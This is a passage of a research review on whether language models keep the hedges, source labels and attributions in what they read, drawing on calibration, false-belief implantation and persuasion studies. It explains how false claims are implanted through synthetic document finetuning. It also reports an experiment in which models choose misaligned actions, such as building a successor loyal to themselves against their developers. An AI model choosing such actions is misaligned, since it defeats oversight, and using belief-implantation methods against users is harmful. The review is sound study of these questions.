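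Generating the whole answer again works badly here, because two chains of reasoning may reach the same conclusion by different steps. Gani and colleagues therefore gave the model the question and its own reasoning up to a certain step, sampled ten continuations, and counted how many were consistent with the original step. They also made two other estimates of the model's confidence, one from the probabilities it gave to possible next words and one from word probabilities combined with its internal representations of earlier steps.

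To isolate the effect of reasoning training, they compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained further on long chains of reasoning. The table gives the results on graduate-level questions, with confidence estimated by the method that uses internal representations:

| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
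| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning-trained | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning-trained | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The training made both models sound far more doubtful, while their estimated confidence rose slightly. *MetaFaith* found the opposite failure, with models sounding more confident than they were. But the effect depends on the training recipe. On very hard expert questions, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.79, compared with 0.55 for Qwen3-8B, which has the same base model.

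These scores aren't comparable with the lower ones in *MetaFaith*. Reasoning models' confidence tends to stay within a narrow range, so Gani and colleagues averaged only over the range that each model used. If a model's confidence always lay between 0.6 and 1, it could score about 0.8 without ever hedging. The averages of 0.66 to 0.78 for the two reasoning models they studied most closely may therefore be less impressive than they seem.

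The choice of confidence estimate also changed the results. Across whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on next-word probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence based on resampling. Nearly all the earlier studies relied on resampling, so their results may depend on that choice. *MetaFaith* used it partly because other estimates had matched the models' wording poorly in early trials. A model may have no single inner level of confidence, in which case its wording can be faithful only to a particular measure of confidence.

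Metacognitive prompts, which had worked well on ordinary models, had almost no effect on the reasoning models' faithfulness on any of the three estimates, though the models' accuracy improved. But Yona, Geva and Matias cite earlier work in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models. The two findings may be compatible, since Gani and colleagues scored the reasoning steps and not the final answer. After hesitating at length in its reasoning, a model can give a well-judged conclusion or drop every doubt from its reply. Finding out whether replies to questions about AI risk convey the model's doubts would therefore require a study of the replies themselves.

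Gani and colleagues' results also illustrate the problem of consistent error. On the very hard expert questions, the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got 6% of the answers right. Its reasoning steps had an average decisiveness of 0.68, close to their average confidence of 0.65, which was measured by their consistency under resampling.

### From factual questions to forecasts

Nearly all the questions in these studies have a correct answer that somebody knows. Yona and colleagues left out ambiguous questions, and Yona, Geva and Matias exclude contested claims and long texts from their argument. None of the studies tested forecasts about AI. The unanswerable questions in *MetaFaith* and in Liu and Cohan's study come closest, and models scored neither consistently better nor consistently worse on them than on other tasks.

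The results on markers give some reason for pessimism. If the confidence behind "likely" changes between a trivia quiz and a science exam, it could easily change again for a question about 2040. The direction of that change is hard to guess. Models might hedge every prediction by default, or they might state familiar predictions as flatly as established facts.

The measurements would also need changes before they could show which. It is easy to judge whether two birth years contradict each other, but "AI will do most office work by 2035" and "AI will do most office work by 2040" can both be true. Probabilities cause a worse problem. Suppose a model says in all 21 answers that the odds of some event are about even. No answer contradicts another, so the method could put the model's confidence near 1, while a judge would put the decisiveness of "about even" near 0.5. The model would then score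 around 0.5 even though it reported the same view every time. A fair test would have to treat the stated probability as the claim and check whether it stays the same across answers.

Scores may also leave out good answers to speculative questions. Yona and colleagues and the *MetaFaith* team excluded cases in which a model declined to answer, because there was no statement to rate. That is reasonable for a question such as who directed a film. But if a user asks in what year AI will surpass humans at everything, the best reply may be "Nobody knows, and experts disagree by decades." If such replies are excluded, a model would be scored only on the replies in which it gave a date.

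A single confidence figure also can't show why a model's answers vary. Yona, Geva and Matias point out that the question may be ambiguous or the model may lack the knowledge, and that each calls for different wording. A model asked whether AI will cause mass unemployment might answer inconsistently because "mass" has no agreed threshold, because it has learned little of the relevant research, or because the research doesn't settle the question. All three could produce a confidence of 0.6 and a "probably". Only the third would justify telling the user that the claim is speculative, but a model can match its hedges to its confidence perfectly without distinguishing that case from the other two.

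## Whether labels on training documents survive training

A model that gives the same answer twenty times has usually learned that answer from its training text. Much of that text came with labels showing how far to trust it, such as the words "a novel" on a title page or a preface in which the writer calls the contents a guess. If the model learns the claim without the label, it may consistently assert something that its source presented as doubtful. Researchers have studied this mainly with content they knew to be false, because it is easy to tell whether a model has accepted it.

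### Implanting false claims

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic document finetuning, which further trains a model on generated documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. For each claim, they wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. A language model then came up with types of document that might exist in that world, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, and wrote and revised thousands of these documents. The team trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight assistant model, on 40,000 of them mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. As in pre-training, the model was trained to predict the next word.

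They did this separately for 24 false claims, which they sorted by plausibility:

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blatantly false | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
| Subtly false | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| False news from before the model's training data ended | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from the LIV league in 2022 |
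| False news from after the training data ended | 5 | The Assad government crushed the Syrian uprising of December 2024 |

One of the subtly false claims concerns AI. It is an invented 2019 theorem that all neural networks above a certain size converge on equivalent solutions. None of the 24 claims is a forecast.

Slocum and colleagues say that a model believes a claim if it treats the claim like things it learned in ordinary training. First, they tested whether a model used a claim when nobody had mentioned it. After training a model on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they challenged the claim by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, or having another model argue against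 the claim for four turns. Third, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones, and checked whether it classified the implanted claim as true.

Claims from three of the four classes generally passed all three tests, but the blatantly false ones were less stable. For example, the model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Prompting produced much shallower beliefs, which models often abandoned when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also reports this weakness. Extra reasoning time barely affected trained beliefs, and larger models held them at least as strongly as smaller ones.

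A stricter probe could still tell most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements in a smaller model, but it failed on all five claims about news from after the training data ended and on three of the five about earlier news. One internal feature that the probe relied on responds to "what if" scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted claims a little like hypotheticals. That would be a faint mark of speculation, but Slocum and colleagues caution that representing a claim differently doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves it. The same kinds of claim still shaped the larger model's answers.

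### Warnings and pretence

In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues added labels to the training text and measured belief again, this time without the labels:

| Label | Position | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that the document is synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | Top of each document | Lower for blatantly false claims, little or no change for others |
| The same notice, with a summary of the false story and a list of its errors | Top of each document | The same |
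| "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan" | Top of each document | The same |
| A notice that the information is false | Start of the user's message or the assistant's reply, in generated chats | The same |
| An instruction to pretend that the false story is true | Top of each document | None left for blatantly false claims, and much lower on one test for the others |
| An instruction to pretend that the false story is true | System prompt (the developer's instructions) of generated chats | None left for any class |

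When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily pointed to the warning. Even without a warning, the original Llama model rated the documents on most of the claims as highly artificial, and training on them still changed its answers.

However, the scoring could have missed warnings that partly worked. In the open-ended test, another model judged whether each answer fitted the true version or the false one, and the team discarded ambiguous answers. Other tests made the model choose between the two versions. If a warning had led the model to say "I've seen 450°F, but I'm not sure it's right", the open-ended test might have dropped that answer, and a forced choice would have hidden the doubt. The results show that warnings rarely prevented belief in plausible claims, but they are weaker evidence on whether warnings made the model less certain.

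### Why a warning might fail

Slocum and colleagues offer two explanations that their experiment can't distinguish between. During training, the model may not use its ability to recognise a warning, or it may register the warning and absorb the content anyway.

The training task suggests another explanation. A document about 450°F ovens has the same sentences whether or not a warning precedes them. Learning the claim helps the model predict those sentences, but learning that the claim is false helps with very few. If this explanation is right, the model could process the warning correctly and still learn little connection between it and the claim.

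The success of the pretence instruction also has several possible explanations. Slocum and colleagues think the instruction directs the changes into something like a role that the model plays, leaving its ordinary truthful answers alone. But the successful version combined the instruction with a chat format and a system prompt that contained the whole false story, so the model could take the details from the prompt without having to store them.

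Neither the chat format nor the story seems enough by itself to stop a model from absorbing false claims. Models still absorbed most of the claims from chats with a plain notice of falsehood, and from documents that opened with a summary of the story and its errors. Combining the two might be enough, even without telling the model to pretend. Training a model on chats whose system prompt only gave the full story and called it false would test this.

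The model may also have learned to make the claim only when the system prompt was present, and the team removed that prompt before testing. Their standard method shows that models can learn this kind of condition. They put a short tag before every training document and didn't train the model to predict the tag. Together with the ordinary web pages, the tag made the model much less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations, but its belief in the claim remained strong. A marker at the top of a document can therefore change when a model mentions a claim without much changing whether the model accepts it.

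Describing the claims as surprising did affect the models. The generated documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and when the researchers asked models whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, the models often named the implanted claim. The words for surprise were part of the documents' prose, while the warnings were separate from it. This difference was an accident of how the documents were written, not a controlled comparison, but the result suggests that a model can retain how its sources described a claim while accepting the claim itself.

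### Attaching a source to each fact

Work on citations also suggests that a label's position matters. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a model to name the training document behind each of its answers. They generated 100,000 short documents about invented people, gave each document an identifier, and continued pre-training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on them. Then they trained the model to answer questions with a citation, using half of the documents, and tested it on the other half.

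An identifier that appeared once, at the start or end of a document, worked poorly. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model linked it to the document as a whole rather than to individual facts. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better but made the training text about 80% longer. With this repetition, when the model answered correctly, its first choice of document was right 47% of the time. A single identifier at the end could also work if the model learned to reproduce the rest of the document before citing it.

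A disclaimer at the top of an essay is like the single identifier, and a "may" or "she predicts" in each sentence is like the repeated one. If the analogy holds, hedges and attributions within sentences should survive training better than the disclaimer. It may not hold, because an identifier shows where a fact came from but doesn't express doubt about it, and the documents were simple lists of facts.

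In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to answers that combine several facts. They added generated text that restates each document's facts in varied ways, so that the model learns to connect a fact with its document's identifier whatever the wording. For speculative claims, such a system could at least lead readers back to the essay or survey, where they could see the original doubt.

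Other researchers have put web addresses before documents during pre-training, mainly to make learning more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched the test results of ordinary training on 100 billion. Scores for a document's educational quality, the closest of these labels to a rating of how far to trust it, made no noticeable difference. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that scrambled addresses worked as well as readable ones. The benefit seems to come from grouping related documents, so a model can gain from a source label without learning what the label means. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that more detailed labels left models with a better internal record of a document's topic, even when the label was blank at test time, but a record of the topic does not show whether the document is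 speculative.

### Learning which sources to trust

A label might still influence learning if the model has also been trained on evidence of how reliable the label is. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two tags made of random letters. Each tag introduced statements that a made-up name, such as "xyz", stood for a famous person, such as Cleopatra. Separate training examples contained questions and answers that used these names. The answers were always consistent with the statements under one tag and never with those under the other.

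The researchers then trained the model on new statements, each with one of the two tags, this time without questions and answers. The model later answered questions about the new names better if the statement had carried the reliable tag. It had never seen evidence for or against these statements, so the difference must have come from how reliable each tag had been in the earlier training. The effect became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size.

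Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two mechanisms. In the first, early training leaves the model in a state where learning a statement with the reliable tag also improves its answers to related questions, because both require similar changes to its weights. They found that these changes were better aligned for the reliable tag. In the second, the model stores the two kinds of statement differently and learns to retrieve the reliable kind. A probe couldn't recover the tag from the model's activations in the standard set-up, so the model is unlikely to look up a statement's tag when it answers. The model may therefore have kept no usable record of the source, even where the source had shaped what it learned.

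The effects were small and the data was artificial. In one test, the model learned statements with a completely new tag better than those with the reliable tag, which the researchers couldn't explain. They also replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped the earlier training. The model seemed to have learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked directly who a name stood for, but not when asked about that person's life.

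*Physics of Language Models* (2024) found a larger benefit from marking good sources. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, adding a special symbol to the start of every useful document greatly increased how much useful knowledge the model stored. The symbol stood in for a domain name such as wikipedia.org.

Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found no strong effect of credibility. They rewrote their documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the implanted beliefs were about equally strong in each case. The two results may be compatible. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' training data, statements with one tag helped the model predict other text and statements with the other tag didn't, so distinguishing between the tags improved its predictions. Slocum and colleagues' documents on a claim all agreed with each other, so giving some sources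 more weight than others would not have helped.

Neither design suits forecasts well. A newspaper can build a record of accuracy on facts that other documents confirm, but the predictions it prints about 2040 can't be checked yet. A model that has learned to treat the newspaper's reporting as reliable might treat those predictions the same way.

### Repetition

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested how the frequency of a claim affects what a model learns. They continued the pre-training of four Qwen2.5 models on texts about 52 well-established facts. Some of the texts gave the correct answer and the rest gave a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille for the capital of France. The researchers varied the share of wrong texts:

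| Texts with the wrong answer | How often models preferred the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55% |

The models' outputs didn't become much more ambiguous when the texts conflicted. At every level, typically 25–35% of outputs were ambiguous, and individual answers tended to flip suddenly after long stable periods. If the same is true of contested forecasts, a model trained on both sides may state one without hedging. But "ambiguous" covered any output that matched neither answer, including garbled ones, so it is a crude measure of doubt.

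Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility when a model reads conflicting texts in its prompt, according to *Whose Facts Win?* (2026). In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, belief in a claim usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 training documents. With the total fixed at 40,000, making the documents more varied hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it led the model to apply the claim much more widely.

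### From one false claim to writing about AI

Predictions about AI have several of the features that made claims easy to implant. They are often plausible, and Slocum and colleagues found that the likelihood the original model assigned to a claim accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in how well training implanted it. Predictions also resemble the false news dated after the training data ended, because the model has no record of events that would contradict them. And people repeat predictions in many forms, often without the labels that came with the original.

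Finetuning on one claim is very different from pre-training on a mixed corpus. Slocum and colleagues gave an already trained assistant tens of thousands of documents that all supported the same claim. A pre-training corpus includes essays that predict catastrophe, replies that dismiss it, surveys that record the disagreement and reviews that describe a novel as fiction. A model can learn what such labels mean from the surrounding text, and training gives it some incentive to do so, because recognizing which texts are fiction or opinion makes reviews and replies easier to predict. That could make labels more durable than they were in the finetuning experiments. But the most repeated version of a claim may never have had a label.

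Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to this situation by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. They then asked the models, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between two actions. One was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own aims against its developers' wishes, for example by building a successor loyal to itself. Some questions had matching documents in the added training text, and others had none:

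| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall to 9% is a clear effect, but the rise from 45% to 51% is hard to interpret because a model choosing at random would score 50%. After post-training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still scored 9% on the questions with matching documents, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

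The added documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots, and nearly all of the events in them were invented. Tice and colleagues didn't report separate results for each type, so we can't tell whether the models gave less weight to the fiction. In another experiment, they added long stories about virtuous AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, and these were much less effective than short, factual-sounding articles. The models may have discounted the stories as fiction, but the stories were also mostly plot and scenery, and their situations were less like those in the test.

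These results concern behaviour, and a model can learn from stories how an AI character acts without accepting that the events happened or will happen. One of the test questions comes from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI's near future that narrates an imagined system's actions in the present tense. A model trained on it might imitate that system, repeat the scenario as a forecast, or correctly describe it as a scenario. Asking the model to choose between two actions can't distinguish the last two.

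The labels that Slocum and colleagues tried all marked the content as false or fake, whereas careful forecasters mark theirs as uncertain. Models might lose a label of uncertainty more easily, because it doesn't contradict the text below it, or less easily, because forecasters tend to repeat their doubts in the text itself. Researchers could test this by training models on versions of the same forecast with the doubt stated at the top, in every sentence or nowhere, and then checking whether the models' answers include it. They would need to score answers like "some forecasters expect this" as a separate category instead of discarding them as ambiguous.

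## Whether models register who is speaking and how they know

When a model answers a question, it can no longer refer to the warnings on its training documents, but a phrase such as "my neighbour says" in the user's message is still there, next to the claim it applies to. Several research teams have varied such phrases and measured whether the answers changed. None of them used forecasts about AI, but their results show whether a marker affects a model's answers at all, which is worth knowing before asking whether the model repeats the marker.

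### Verb endings that mark the source

Turkish has two past-tense endings, which linguists write as -DI and -mIş. *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* means "Ahmet saw Ali" and suggests that the speaker witnessed it. Changing *gördü* to *görmüş* means that the speaker inferred it or heard it from someone. The division isn't strict, and linguists disagree about whether -DI marks direct evidence or is a plain past tense that makes the speaker sound more committed to the claim.

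*Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) tested whether the choice of verb ending also depends on how much the speaker trusts a source. Each test sentence named an outside source and stopped before the verb. One began "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water", and its counterpart named the lady next door instead. The speaker has the news second-hand in both, so a rule based only on whether the speaker witnessed the event would give both the same ending.

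Seventy-five native speakers supplied the missing word. Ten language models then completed 200 such sentences under three sets of instructions. The table gives the share of -DI among answers that used either ending, first for trusted sources and then for untrusted ones:

| | Free completion | Past tense requested | Choice of two verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 67.7% → 51.8% | not tested | not tested |
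| Gemma 3 27B | 98.5% → 88.9% | 97.9% → 84.5% | 78.9% → 66.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned for Turkish | 98.8% → 91.9% | 100% → 97.8% | 60.0% → 44.0% |
| Orbita v0.1 | 67.5% → 81.5% | 76.0% → 57.9% | 91.0% → 84.0% |

Most of the other models showed no reliable shift, and some rarely produced either ending. Orbita shifted in the wrong direction on free completion. When the models chose between two verbs, no single model's shift was statistically reliable after correction for the number of models tested.

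Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that the models don't reliably reproduce the human pattern. That is fair for the ten models as a group, most of which are small, but it understates how closely Gemma 3 27B matched the native speakers. It shifted in the expected direction all three times, by 10 to 13 points, compared with 16 for the speakers. They also note that most models picked the "expected" ending only 50 to 58% of the time when choosing between two verbs, but the native speakers' answers would score 58% by the same measure.

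Gemma 3 differs from people more clearly in its general preference for -DI. In an invented example, if it had to report in Turkish that an AI system had copied itself to another server, it would probably use this firmer ending whether the source was an official incident report or an anonymous post. The ending alone would make the sentence sound more certain. The test covered only past events, so it doesn't show how models would mark a forecast.

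### Nineteen ways to state a falsehood

English speakers have to add words to get the same effect. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) compared 19 types of wording by using each to tell models something false. They altered 3,462 facts and asked two yes-or-no questions about each. If the false statement made London the capital of France, for example, they asked whether London was the capital and whether Paris was. They counted the claim as accepted only if the model said yes to London and no to Paris. They included only facts that the model got right without the false statement.

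They tested 18 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and analysed 16 of them. Half of the 18 had only pre-training and half had post-training as well. These are some of the wordings, with their effect on how readily models accepted the claim:

| Wording | Example | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Remember that London is the capital of France." | Higher |
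| Authority | "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London." | Higher |
| Supposition | "Suppose London is the capital of France." | Higher |
| Hearsay | "I've heard that London is the capital of France." | No reliable difference |
| Strong certainty | "The capital of France is definitely London." | No reliable difference |
| Weak certainty | "The capital of France might be London." | Lower |
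| Someone's belief | "My brother believes the capital of France is London." | Lower |

The statistical test compared the wordings' average ranks across models, so it shows their order but not how much they differ. Larger models and post-trained ones generally accepted fewer of the false claims, though Qwen3 8B accepted more after post-training.

The models were sensibly cautious about "might" and "my brother believes", which suggests that they register both markers. But they were also more easily persuaded by a tone suited to small children ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"), though tone is no evidence that a claim is true. Suppositions are harder to judge. Someone who writes "suppose" wants the model to play along, so answering yes may show that it understood the word. A yes or no can't show whether the model was playing along or had accepted the claim. That difference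 matters for claims about AI's future, because so much writing on the subject consists of scenarios.

A forecast also has no known answer for the model to rely on, so the wording could matter more than it did for the capital of France.

### Hearsay in newer models

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested much newer models on everyday scenes. A model read a description and estimated the probability of a statement about it. In a separate query, the model also received a sentence that made the statement more or less likely, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

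When presented as something learned, the new sentence moved GPT-6.1 Sol's estimate by an average of 25.3 points in the expected direction. Presenting it as hearsay reduced that shift by 5.4 points. The reduction was 3.1 points from 22.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 4.1 from 28.3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning effort. Of the 15 model set-ups that Jhang tested, 13 showed a reliable reduction, ranging from 2.0 to 8.9 points.

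These three models thus discounted a claim's effect by about 14 to 21% when its source was an unnamed "someone". Jhang had no human estimates for comparison, so we don't know whether that is the right amount. It seems reasonable for a street scene, about which a stranger has little reason to lie. A rumour that a lab has secretly built superintelligence would deserve a far larger discount, and the study doesn't show whether models would apply one. Hearsay also made estimates move in the wrong direction slightly more often. For GPT-6.1 Sol, this happened in 11.7% of cases instead of 9.2%.

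### Belief, knowledge and fact

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, examined whether models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Their test, KaBLE, puts 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false, into 13 kinds of question. One kind reads "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, even when X is false, because the question is about the user's belief. Another kind concerns the beliefs of a third person, such as Mary.

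The published version of the study covered 24 models. The publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives these figures for how much less often models acknowledged a false belief than a true one:

| Models | The user's belief | A third person's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Released before GPT-4o (May 2024) | 38.6% | 15.5% |
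| GPT-4o and later | 34.3% | 1.6% |

The newer models could therefore track Mary's false beliefs almost as well as her true ones. They were also about 91% accurate at judging whether a statement was true. They had difficulty when the user was mistaken, because they tended to correct the user instead of answering the question.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the first-person test with 18 phrasings on ten open-weight models, including the newer Qwen 3.5 family. In one exchange, the user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade. Gemma 3 12B noted that it was Urban II and concluded that the user did not suppose it was Urban III.

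For "I believe", the models were on average 28 points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. The gap was 50 points for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain". For "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims, which makes sense if they were checking facts, since a user who doubts a false claim is right. The gap varied widely between models. For "I believe", it was 3 points for Gemma 3 27B but 61 for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, even though Qwen is newer.

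The models' written reasoning supports the same explanation. In 43% of a sample of 9,000 answers, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. When Nguyen and Salim added a reminder that the job was "not fact checking", accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% for "believe" and three similar phrasings. Telling the models to check facts lowered it to 37%. Nguyen and Salim call the problem task confusion, meaning that the models could answer the question but answered a different one.

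The question is arguably odd. People seldom ask a chatbot what they have just told it they believe, so a model might reasonably treat it as a request to check the belief, and a correction is often the more helpful reply. Correcting the belief does more harm when the user wants an accurate record, as when a doctor notes down what a patient believes. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models, so it is also unclear how common the problem still is in the strongest systems.

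### One forecast, three introductions

Suppose a user called Maria tells an assistant that AI will do most office work by 2035, and asks it to put her remark in the minutes of a meeting. The forecast stays the same, but she could introduce it in three ways (all the sentences here are invented):

| What Maria writes | A faithful entry | An unfaithful entry |
|---|---|---|
| "I know that AI will do most office work by 2035." | "Maria is certain that AI will do most office work by 2035." | "Maria knows that AI will do most office work by 2035." |
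| "I believe that AI will do most office work by 2035." | "Maria believes that AI will do most office work by 2035." | "Maria is certain that AI will do most office work by 2035." |
| "A company's chief executive says that AI will do most office work by 2035." | "Maria reported a company chief executive's prediction that AI will do most office work by 2035." | "Maria believes that AI will do most office work by 2035." |

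The first case is the trickiest because the unfaithful entry repeats Maria's own verb. Writing that she "knows" something implies that it is true, and nobody can yet vouch for this forecast. Writing that she "is certain" attributes the claim to her and preserves the strength of her conviction. The assistant could tell her separately that the forecast is uncertain, but writing "Maria thinks AI might do most office work" would misreport how sure she is.

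In the second case, the entry has to name Maria and use a verb no stronger than hers. Even if the assistant thinks the forecast is unlikely, that is no reason to omit or correct her belief in the minutes.

In the third case, the chief executive made the prediction and Maria only passed it on, perhaps because she found it absurd. A faithful entry also records that the speaker was a chief executive, since a reader may want to allow for a commercial interest. If Maria later asked "What do I think about this?", the assistant should reply that she hasn't said.

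### Missing a marker or leaving it out

If the minutes read "AI will do most office work by 2035", the assistant may have failed to understand that this was the executive's prediction, or it may have understood and left the executive out. The text is the same either way, but asking "Who predicted this?" can help to tell the two apart, because an assistant that answers correctly had the information and didn't use it.

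Large models seem to understand who believes what, at least in simple cases. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports a test in which one character has a false belief about a colour, a second character knows the truth, and the model has to state what the second thinks the first believes. Models with only pre-training failed at every size tested, up to 32 billion parameters, and so did post-trained models below about 7 billion. Frontier models made no errors. When a frontier model leaves out "the chief executive says", it is therefore more likely to have dropped the attribution than to have misunderstood it, much as the models that rewrote medical documents dropped hedges they could recognise.

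A model can also register who is speaking without giving the source its proper weight. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, the newest of them GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a named news site gave a particular figure, often a wrong one, and asked again. For two sites cited on the same question, the models changed their answer more for the more reliable site only 51 to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%.

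Part of the problem was that the models judged the sites poorly. When the researchers had them rate each site's reliability before answering again, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with an established measure. The models also didn't fully act on their ratings, which correlated at only 0.46 with how far their answers moved. Telling two of the models that a web search had confirmed the site gave this figure made little difference, so doubt about whether the user had reported the site correctly doesn't fully explain the weak response.

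*Whose Facts Win?* seems to show the opposite. The 13 open-weight models it tested generally preferred facts from government agencies and newspapers to the same kind of facts from private individuals and social media accounts. But the sources and facts were fictional, so the models had no prior knowledge of them, and each source's name made its type obvious. The two results are compatible if models respond to broad types of source but hardly distinguish between sources of the same type. A model might then give a government report on AI more weight than an anonymous post, while treating a forecaster with a good record and one with a poor record almost alike.

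## What readers come to believe

Hedges and attributions help readers only if readers act on them. Several teams have tested whether people believe an AI's answer less when it sounds unsure. They used trivia, medical questions, exam questions and online debates, but no claims about AI's future, so this section's conclusions about forecasts are extrapolated from other subjects.

### Two ways to measure a change of mind

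*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 304 adults in the United States. Each participant judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions from a Reddit debating forum. For each one, they set a slider between 0% (certainly false, or completely disagree) and 100% (certainly true, or completely agree), read an AI-generated answer, and set the slider again. The slider didn't allow 50%, so participants had to take a side.

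The researchers subtracted 50 from each rating, so that its sign shows which side the person took and its size shows how strongly. Let $x_i$ be the first rating, $x_p$ the second, and $a$ the AI's side (1 for, −1 against). A belief switch means that the person changed sides:

$$\text{switch} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_i \cdot x_p < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A belief shift is the distance the person moved towards the AI's side:

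$$\text{shift} = a \cdot (x_p - x_i)$$

Suppose two people read an answer supporting the claim that AI will do most office work by 2035 (an invented example). Ana's confidence in the claim rises from 40% to 60%, and Ben's rises from 60% to 90%. A study that counted only people whose confidence crossed 50% would record no effect on Ben, although his confidence rose by 30 points and Ana's by 20.

### Plain statements persuaded most

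Each answer was brief or detailed. Brief answers had one source, one fact and at most one statistic, while detailed ones had at least two of each. Each answer also had one of three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Wording | Average shift | Switches, compared with low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Hedges such as "I'm not sure" | 10.6 | |
| Medium | Plain statement | 15.6 | More |
| High | Phrases such as "undoubtedly" | 13.2 | No reliable difference |

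"Medium" is a slightly misleading name, because these answers stated the claim without words like "probably". The language model wrote this way when nobody told it to sound sure or unsure.

Extra detail also increased the average shift by about 3.7 points. Plain wording and extra detail each more than doubled the odds of a switch. Combining them worked best because each helped, but Wu and colleagues found no sign that either strengthened the other's effect.

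Emphatic answers moved people further than hedged ones but didn't make them reliably more likely to change sides. Wu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence puts readers off, but they didn't test this. They also compared plain and emphatic answers only with hedged ones, not with each other, so the advantage of plain wording over emphatic wording is less certain than the table suggests. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) provide some support for it in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, reporting that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones.

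A model that rewrites "AI may do most office work by 2035" as "AI will do most office work by 2035" has turned a hedged claim into a plain one. If the results carry over to forecasts, the model has replaced the least persuasive of the three wordings with the most persuasive, without adding "certainly".

Hedges can also push readers away from an answer. Participants moved away from the AI's side after about 23% of the hedged answers, compared with about 17.5% of the others. Some had misread which side the AI was on, as happened in a tenth of all trials, but others may have taken the doubt as a reason to believe the opposite. A reader who hears that AI "might" transform medicine could misread the hedge in this way and come away expecting less of AI than before.

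### Doubt in the first person

In an earlier experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters who expresses the doubt. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on exactly half of the questions. In two groups, a randomly chosen half of its answers opened with a hedge, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Everyone could look things up.

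| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but…" on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
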